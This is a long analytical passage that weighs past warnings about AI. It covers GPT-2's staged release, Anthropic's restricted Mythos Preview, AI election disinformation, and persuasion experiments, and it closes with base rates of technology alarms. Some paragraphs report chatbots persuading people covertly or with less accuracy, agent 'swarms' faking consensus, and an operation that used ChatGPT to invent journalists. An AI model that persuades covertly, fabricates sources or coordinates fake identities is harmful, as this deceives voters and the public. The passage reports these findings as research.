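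The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in that announcement. They spread through headlines, one of which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called "overwrought". According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives said they did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but weren't sure it was safe, and were mainly worried about text generators in general. The Next Web still held OpenAI partly responsible, because the company's email to journalists had mixed news about one model with the ethics of releasing any model. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributed the phrase to OpenAI as a direct quotation.

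In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its decision again in six months. In May it adopted what it called *staged release*, which means publishing a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions, while watching for misuse. It released GPT-2 in four steps, counting the small model it had already published.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
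| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

The last step came on 5 November 2019, the date of *OpenAI Language Model Update* (Nagel, 2019). During the staged release, OpenAI shared the larger versions privately with researchers studying how people might misuse them.

### The case against withholding it

Some critics thought OpenAI wanted publicity. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had early access to the results under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. He concluded, in effect, that OpenAI had "intentionally blown it up" to get attention. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned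 "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Gardner's complaint about access was reasonable, since outside experts could not check the model, but OpenAI could have wanted attention and still been right about the risk.

Other critics thought GPT-2 was too weak to worry about. IEEE Spectrum quotes the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who called the research "perfectly ordinary". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. But OpenAI was worried about deceptive text "at scale", which a program can produce much more cheaply than a person can.

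Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made the argument about GPT-2's weakness more carefully in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He noticed that in OpenAI's showcase sample, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the unicorns have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He thought none of the published samples was good enough to misuse directly. He later corrected the article because he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. The right ones were closer in quality to the samples OpenAI had showcased.

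Zhang was more concerned about open research. AI had advanced quickly because researchers published programs that others could test and build on, and he feared other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy. He also thought publicity was a better defence than secrecy against technologies that deceive people. Stalin could have his enemies erased from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done much less damage because everybody knows about it. If OpenAI feared that somebody would misuse the model before the public could adjust, Zhang wanted it to set a date for releasing everything.

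Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had built his own version of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model mostly slowed work on countermeasures. He said models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for recognising the text they produced.

The remaining argument was that anyone with some money could copy GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches AI, estimated the cost in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). The previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so he calculated that it would need about 80 processors for a month, or ten rented servers at roughly $5,300 each. He doubled the total of about $50,000 to allow for mistakes. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that copying was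 so easy that the staged release had not been particularly useful, though it might set a precedent.

These arguments don't fit together well, because if GPT-2 was ordinary and cheap to copy, withholding it for nine months did little harm to research. Zhang could answer that he was more worried about the precedent than about this one model.

Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. He compared the problem to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to warn the people affected before publishing it, so that they can prepare. He thought a few months' warning about GPT-2 was a good thing. But he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government trying to sway an election. Such a government could easily afford $100,000, while many of the people who would have to defend against it could not.

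The staged release also had firmer defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang, argued that Photoshop was a poor precedent because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release a useful experiment.

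### What OpenAI found

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed news articles written by GPT-2. In results OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show them, as a propagandist would.

In a later Cornell survey, which OpenAI reported with the final release in November, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10. The 774-million version scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI had already published the 774-million version, and the full model scored only 0.19 points higher, which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

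Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies *fine-tuned* GPT-2, or trained it further on a particular kind of text. They made versions for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism, and each could write propaganda for its ideology. The experiment showed that extremists could have used GPT-2 this way, but gave no evidence that any had.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and warned that this was too low to rely on alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It will catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts will be by people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

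OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no actual cases and no programs or instructions for doing so. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

### After the full release

By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, which supports the critics who said replication would be easy. But several laboratories held back their largest models. In *Addendum*, the maker of one replica with 1.5 billion parameters also explained a decision not to publish it, though it turned out to perform much worse than the original. So replication did not immediately make OpenAI's delay useless, though larger language models were publicly available by November.

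OpenAI then dropped the precaution and released the full model to everyone. This was a good test of the warning about GPT-2, because if the warning was right, a flood of spam or fake news should have appeared within months, and none did. Nine months of publicity may have made readers more suspicious, but that would hardly have stopped spammers from trying. The release is a weaker test for small-scale misuse, since machine-written text is hard to recognise.

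The critics who said GPT-2 itself was not much of a threat were right. Zhang's dismissal was sound because he had read the samples and explained why he thought they were too poor to misuse. But that evidence could not justify dismissing OpenAI's broader concern about what language models would become as they improved.

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded its rival Anthropic. In 2024, he wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out far later. He also thought the effects were less significant than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use so far, he wrote, was one OpenAI had missed, the mass production of poor-quality writing to make money online.

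Clark blamed the bad timing partly on a failure of imagination. He and his colleagues had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but few groups had OpenAI's skills. Most people who misused language models started only after products like ChatGPT made them easy to use. He also regretted making claims without experiments to support them. For example, OpenAI had tested whether people believed fake news articles but had not run similar tests for impersonation.

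He even suspected that the slow release had backfired by provoking other researchers into building copies to prove OpenAI wrong. No such restriction could have lasted long. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculates that the cost had fallen to about $250 by 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gives about $20 for a model of this class but doesn't specify the size.

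Clark's account is credible about his own mistakes, since he had no obvious reason to invent them. But it contains no measurements of misuse, so his view that the effects were smaller than expected is a judgment. He also draws a large political conclusion from one episode, that governments should be wary of strict rules such as licences for AI developers.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution". The company said it had expected at the time that AI would become powerful in one sudden leap, so it practised for that moment by treating weak models as dangerous. It now expected gradual progress and preferred "iterative deployment", releasing each model and learning from how people use it.

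Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected strongly. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that none of the caution depended on a belief in a sudden leap. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He feared the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to be careful, so the company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

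The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. In it, OpenAI did not mention a sudden leap and predicted that safety concerns would "grow over time". Clark also remembers seeing GPT-2 as an early step and expecting stronger models to come from simply making it bigger. But Brundage makes the plan sound neater than it was, because OpenAI did not announce the staged release until May.

Clark and Brundage disagree less than they seem to. Even if OpenAI was wrong about how soon the harm would come, it could still have been reasonable to delay the full release for nine months while researchers looked into the risk. The delay had few downsides, and OpenAI ended it when the evidence was reassuring.

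### Claude Mythos Preview

The comparison with GPT-2 returned in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and restricted who could use it. Under Project Glasswing, eleven partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

This time the developer had test results. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that an automated tool had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview could also write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working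 exploits, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic made these measurements itself and stood to gain from impressive results, but some people outside the company had noticed a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been mostly junk until "something happened a month ago". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both men were describing AI tools in general, so their accounts could not confirm the numbers for Mythos Preview, but they made the danger more believable.

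About two months later, Anthropic opened its new model to paying customers, with safeguards. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this the same trick that OpenAI had played in 2019: "scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who had all co-written the GPT-2 announcement, had since moved to Anthropic. He added that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warning and that the world had not ended.

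Marcus is right about the incentive, since announcing that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. But the later release does not show that the warning was insincere, because Anthropic had said from the start, according to The Decoder, that it would develop safeguards and then make models of this class widely available.

The absence of a disaster is also poor evidence here. For most of those two months, only selected organisations had access to Mythos, and they were using it to fix the flaws an attacker would need. Anthropic then replaced one precaution with another. OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model for anyone to modify, which tested what would happen without precautions, and nobody has run that test on Mythos. Marcus was also writing before the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026.

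GPT-2's harmlessness is almost no evidence that a much stronger model is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model able to attack computers would cause serious harm if anyone could use it freely. Learning that GPT-2 was harmless shouldn't change that estimate, because GPT-2 could not attack computers and would have been harmless whether or not the stronger model was dangerous. The physicists who checked the atomic bomb reasoned the same way when they insisted on new calculations before anyone tested a larger bomb.

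In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses GPT-2 to argue that if a technology improves exponentially and people respond only to harm they can already see, they will respond too late. This is a good reason not to wait for a disaster, but it doesn't establish how early to act, and OpenAI's list of misuses was years early.

Iterative deployment has a similar weakness. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that it works best when developers release models often, with small changes each time. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which looks like an ordinary improvement. But on the Firefox test, the number of working exploits rose about ninetyfold, so years of experience with Opus 4.6 would not have shown what people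 could do with its successor.

GPT-2 is better evidence about how far to trust the people who gave the warning. Clark and his colleagues correctly predicted several kinds of misuse but expected them much too soon, so there is some reason to doubt them when they say that a new danger has arrived. The reasonable response is to ask for the experiments that Clark wished OpenAI had done in 2019. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could point to working exploits.

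## Predictions of a flood of AI disinformation

In 2019, OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news. That fear returned and grew stronger after the company released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fluent text now cost almost nothing to produce, and convincing pictures and cloned voices soon followed. More than 60 countries were due to vote in 2024, and many people expected AI to seriously disrupt some of those elections.

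### What people predicted

A few predictions had numbers and dates. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, repeated an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts on global dangers ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. It also ranked AI-generated falsehoods second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, according to a review by Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler for the Munich Security Conference (2024).

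Other predictions were vivid but hard to check. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb". *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI and elections, quotes an early warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

Most of these warnings combined three claims: that AI would greatly increase the amount of false content, make it more persuasive, and change election results. The third frightened people most, but it doesn't follow from the other two, because a campaign can publish many persuasive lies that hardly anyone reads.

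Builders were divided. In one survey that Simon and Altay cite, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Yann LeCun, who had mocked OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, was the best-known builder to dismiss the danger. After his employer, Meta, released its language model LLaMA in 2023, he told the New York Times that nobody could stop people from creating dangerous nonsense, but it was possible to stop it from spreading.

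### The distribution argument

LeCun had an interest in saying this, since Meta was giving away the model that people were worried about. His argument also depended on companies like Meta taking precautions to block disinformation. Several academics reached a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone would block it. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, had published their doubts in 2023. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had also published theirs that year, predicting that LLaMA would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation.

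They argued that a falsehood can affect an election only if somebody makes it, voters see it, some of them believe it, and the belief changes how they vote. AI makes falsehoods much cheaper to produce, but they were already cheap. Suppose a fake video costs $300 to make without AI and $10,000 to put in front of a large audience. Making the video for nothing would cut the total cost by about 3%.

Voters already get more political messages than they can read, so a new fake has to compete for attention with all of them, as well as with sport and entertainment. The main exception is a subject on which there is little other information, such as an obscure local race, where a fake might be the first thing a voter finds.

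The academics also emphasised that people who consume a lot of misinformation mostly seek it out because it supports what they already think. For example, people who dislike vaccines are much more likely to visit websites that attack them. People who seek out misinformation can already find more than they could ever read, so adding to the supply changes little, and they don't need it to be well made. Simon and Altay point out in *Generative AI and elections* that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a high-quality one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. Using AI to improve a video does little to make the person sharing it more trustworthy.

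The weak point in this argument is the assumption that AI helps only to produce disinformation, when it can also help distribute it. The Munich Security Conference review notes that AI makes networks of fake accounts cheaper to run and harder to spot, and that it can fill a fake news site with harmless articles so that the few deceptive ones look credible.

### The elections of 2024

After most of the 2024 elections, Kapoor and Narayanan tested their prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. A deepfake is AI-made audio, video or imagery of something that never happened. They took all 78 cases from the magazine WIRED's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. For each case, they decided whether anyone had meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what the same content would have cost without AI.

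In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters and told them so. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but a video editor, a voice actor or someone with Photoshop could have made a similar fake without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In one of them, the supposed deepfake was actually a video with a hired actor.

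The study is useful but limited. Kapoor and Narayanan made the cost estimates themselves, and a few hundred dollars per fake would add up quickly for someone who wanted thousands of different ones. Another list, kept by the German Marshall Fund, had 133 entries, though it started earlier than WIRED's. Neither number looks like a flood, but WIRED's list is a poor way to measure one because it could include only the cases somebody had noticed.

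Fact-checkers' records are better for this, because they show how much of the false content was AI-generated. Simon and Altay collected several such counts.

| Where | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Meta's other platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during the elections | Under 1% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
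| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Misinformation recorded by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |

Meta reported its own figure and had reason to want a low one, but the independent counts are not much higher. A more serious problem is that fact-checkers may have missed machine-written text. If they spotted only one AI item in five, Meta's 1% should have been 5%. Even then, most falsehoods would have been old-fashioned ones, such as real pictures with false captions, slowed-down videos and invented quotations.

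Slovakia's September 2023 election is the strongest candidate for an election changed by a deepfake. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which the leader of the liberal Progressive Slovakia party seemed to discuss rigging the result, and his party then lost unexpectedly. Nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which may explain both why the recording spread and why the party lost. In January 2024, up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Officials exposed it quickly, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind it $6 million.

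That fine was a precaution against more such calls. American states also passed laws against political deepfakes, technology companies signed an agreement at Munich to combat them, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions. The Munich Security Conference review counts these measures among four reasons why AI had so little effect, so the preparedness paradox applies here too. But anybody could run an openly released model on their own computer, where companies could not enforce their rules. Most people who wanted to deceive voters used older methods that were just as easy and often no better regulated. Precautions probably explain part of why AI had so little effect, but the lack of need for it explains more.

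### How much of the web AI writes

The claim about quantity looked stronger in 2025 than it had in 2024. In October 2025 Graphite, a search marketing company, published an analysis of 65,000 English-language articles from a large public archive of the web. Using an AI-writing detector, it found that by November 2024 about half of new articles were mostly machine-written. The share then stayed roughly level until the data ended in May 2025. Ahrefs, another search marketing company, found some AI text in 74% of about 900,000 new pages from April 2025, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written.

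The two results differ partly because the companies counted different things, and detectors make mistakes in both directions. Still, the forecasters who expected AI to produce an enormous amount of text were right. Europol's 90% figure was too high if it referred only to content that AI wrote on its own, but it may prove fairly close if it included all content involving AI in any way.

None of this shows that there are more lies. Most machine-written articles are meant to attract clicks with recipes, product reviews and advice, and Graphite found that people still wrote 86% of the articles in Google's search results. On the first claim, as of 2025, the flood of AI content has arrived, but nobody has shown that a flood of AI falsehoods reached voters. This supports the distribution argument, because the amount of text grew enormously while most of it went unread.

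### Persuasion experiments

The claim about persuasion has proved much more accurate, largely because AI can now do more than make fakes. A chatbot can argue with someone and answer their objections.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, covering 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. A bigger model or a message tailored to the individual mattered less. The small effect of tailoring supports Simon and Altay, who had doubted the popular fear that AI would find each voter's psychological weak spot.

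The team also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the chatbots made, and the result was less comforting. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and they got more of it wrong when pushed to give more.

These experiments left open whether a chatbot could persuade people better than a skilled person could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them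 world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

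The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't help them significantly. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of people.

The AI won by writing faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI's replies as short and slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The AI may not be especially good at manipulation, but a campaign that can use a chatbot has no reason to limit the length or speed of its replies.

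Participants can change a rating on a screen without giving anything up, so the team also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money to Save the Children. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers also instructed chatbots to get participants to sign real British petitions, without revealing that they were trying to persuade anyone.

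As of June 2026, the second claim is true for text conversations. Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025 that language models were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages, which is now partly out of date. But most people who warned about AI disinformation in 2023 and 2024 were thinking of fake videos and recordings, and there is still little evidence that a more realistic fake persuades more voters than a crude one.

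### From a conversation to an election

A chatbot that can move someone 13 points in an experiment may still hardly affect an election. The participants had agreed to take part and were usually paid. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants could not leave the page for the first 30 seconds. In Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, the typical conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much time, and those who did would probably already be interested in politics and have firm opinions.

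Persuasion also depends on the topic. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about policies, on which many people have only vague opinions, whereas voters usually know a good deal about the main candidates. In December 2025 Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar chatbots moved opposing voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points. American voters had strong feelings about Trump and had already heard most of the arguments.

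The effect also fades. A month after the 2025 experiments, participants retained somewhat more than a third of the shift. That is more than sceptics might have expected, but it means a conversation in September would have much less effect in November.

Experiments with real campaigns suggest that political messages can have little effect on voters. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on American general elections, in which canvassing and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In a later experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, and the ads had a minimal effect.

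Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot persuades one in 20 of them to switch sides. That moves 0.1% of the vote and changes the margin between two candidates by 0.2 percentage points. This would change the result only in a very close race, and the other side can use a chatbot too. But some races are that close, so some danger remains.

It also depends on the campaign having to find its own audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to a general chatbot every week, so a company that instructed its chatbot to favour one candidate would not have to find one. Simon and Altay accept that this could happen, but expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and punish the company. At the moment the audience for political advice is small. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only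 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also cites research showing that people ask chatbots for facts much more often than for opinions on how to vote.

### The American midterms of 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a harder test than 2024 because the technology was much better and campaigns were much less reluctant to use it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, estimated that spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the midterms. One of these ads showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

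These numbers are probably too low. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that its staff looked for disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so they would miss any ad that hid its use of AI well. By September, 69% of the ads they had found carried no disclaimer. Still, $187 million is only about 1.2% of the more than $15 billion spent on the 2024 elections.

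More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, but Democrats won in a landslide. El-Sayed won, and so did James Talarico in Texas, whom an AI video had shown defacing a Bible with a crayon. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes strategists from both parties who thought the ads had not been pivotal or memorable. One suggested that many were too absurd to work.

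That is informed opinion, not a measurement, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Ken Paxton, Talarico's opponent, had beaten Senator John Cornyn in the Republican primary, where a pro-Paxton ad used AI to show Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. Neither that victory nor his defeat in November is good evidence of whether such ads work. The polls are a little more informative because many of them predicted the Democratic victory, which makes a large last-minute effect unlikely. But they would already have reflected any effect that had built up over the summer.

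Foreign governments mostly struggled to reach an audience. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found three groups of China-linked accounts whose posts drew attention mainly from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to spread more than 150,000 posts about American, Israeli and French politics, but there was no sign that it swayed American voters.

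*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 stories, which real small and medium-sized news outlets published. The operators reached those outlets' existing readers, so they didn't need to build their own audience. Most of the stories were about relations between Iran and the United States, not the midterms, and OpenAI eventually caught the operation. It is still the best example of AI helping a falsehood get past the stage where Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to stop.

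In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in *Science* about a more ambitious version of this. They described "swarms" of AI agents, each with a lasting identity and memory, which could join online communities, adjust to how people respond and coordinate to make a fringe opinion look popular. Two of the researchers, David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, had worked on the 2025 persuasion experiments. Their warning accounts for the distribution argument, because a swarm would supply the trusted acquaintances that a fake video lacks. Observers of the midterms reported nothing like it, but an effective swarm would be hard to detect, and ten months without a known case is weak evidence against a warning about where the technology is heading.

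As of November 2026, there is no good evidence that AI has changed the result of any national election. An effect large enough to justify comparisons to an atomic bomb would have been hard to miss. Small effects in close races are still possible, and the Slovak case remains unresolved.

Election results also can't show whether people have stopped believing true things. In India, a politician dismissed a recording of himself as a deepfake, although fact-checkers found it authentic. Researchers call the benefit dishonest people get from being able to claim that real evidence is fake the "liar's dividend". Kapoor and Narayanan called it a real danger and excluded it from their dismissal.

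### How good the dismissals were

Simon, Altay, Kapoor and Narayanan were right to dismiss the fear that deepfakes would decide the 2024 elections. They published their reasons beforehand, drawing on decades of research on advertising, voting and who reads misinformation. The evidence afterwards matched their predictions.

LeCun reached much the same conclusion from a weaker argument. He was right that distribution matters more than production, but he expected platforms to control it. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme, and it and other social media companies have cut the teams that police their platforms. The midterms still passed quietly, which suggests that limited attention and demand did more to contain disinformation than the moderators he had relied on.

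Kapoor and Narayanan went further, saying they didn't think better technology would eventually make AI disinformation effective. They had good evidence about fake pictures and recordings, which voters glance at and mostly ignore, but much less about a machine that can win a 14-minute argument. They wrote before anyone had shown that such a machine could beat a champion debater.

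## How often technology warnings have proved true

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often warnings about technology prove true, because people remember them for the drama or for a lesson they like. Finding the rate requires collecting many warnings and judging each one. Mazur examined 31 health warnings and found that 18 were true. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that only four were real false alarms. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Hansen and Tickner examined only warnings that had already been called false.

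### Mazur's 31 warnings

Mazur took his cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless about technologies that had become public controversies. They date from 1948 to 1971 and include fluoride in drinking water, the insecticide DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), the notice for a talk Mazur gave about the work, also lists thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate (MSG). Because Lawless had drawn up the list decades earlier, Mazur had less freedom to pick cases that suited him.

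Mazur judged each warning by what scientists had learned in the 30 to 50 years since. He believes that scientists usually come to agree about an alleged hazard, given enough time. They now agree that CFCs destroy ozone, for example, while research has not supported the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia. He classified all 31 warnings as either valid or not valid, so his method depends on scientists having settled every case.

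Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid, or 58%. If the cases were a random sample of similar warnings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 41% to 74%. His result is therefore consistent with most such warnings being false, but also with nearly three-quarters being true. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in his verdicts. If he was wrong about three of the warnings he called valid, the share drops to 48%.

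Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated true warnings from false ones at the start. According to Resources, he found that warnings were more often true if the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a citizens' group. They were also more often true if they appeared when the news was not already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had pushed unusually hard were true about as often as the rest.

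These findings are useful but tentative, because splitting 31 cases leaves groups too small to compare reliably. If 11 of 15 warnings from research institutions had proved true (73%), compared with 7 of the other 16 (44%), chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. A study this small could also miss a real effect of hype. Still, builders often cite overheated coverage as a reason to dismiss a warning, and Mazur found no support for that.

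DDT shows how the signs of a false alarm can mislead. Rachel Carson, whose 1962 book *Silent Spring* made the insecticide notorious, wrote as a journalist and not as a scientist at a research institution. Her readers also remembered two recent alarms, a true one about thalidomide and one about weedkiller on cranberries that Resources calls false. Her warning therefore had both signs, yet Hansen and Tickner class DDT as a real risk. She also gave at least two warnings, one about wildlife and one about cancer in people, and we can't tell from a single verdict which of them was right.

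Mazur's signs also do not separate builders from outsiders. Citizens' groups are usually outsiders, but so are many research scientists, including Molina and Rowland, who did not manufacture the CFCs they warned about.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner instead studied precautions that somebody had called an overreaction. When the European Environment Agency prepared its first volume on ignored warnings, published in 2001, the editors invited industry representatives to send in examples of unnecessary precautions but received no suitable ones. To fill the gap, the researchers searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases. The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The 2013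 chapter covers the same number of cases and accepts the same four as real overreactions, so it doesn't confirm the result independently.

For each case, the researchers looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and then at journal articles. If the reviews disagreed, the researchers usually rejected the claim that a warning was a false alarm. They accepted it despite some disagreement if most scientists in the field agreed on why the dissenters were wrong. They also checked whether any government had imposed a rule.

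The table counts their verdicts on all 88 cases and on the cases they credit to three of their main sources. Lieberman and Kwon listed unfounded scares, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky questioned many environmental warnings in his 1995 book *But Is It True?* Some cases appear in more than one column.

| Verdict | All cases | Lieberman and Kwon | Mazur | Wildavsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
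| Real risk | 28 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| The jury is still out | 32 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 88 | 28 | 8 | 7 |

About a third of the cases were real risks. Acid rain was one, although Wildavsky had argued that it did little or no harm to American forests, crops, lakes or people. A US government programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed sensitive ones, especially high-elevation spruce and fir forests in the east.

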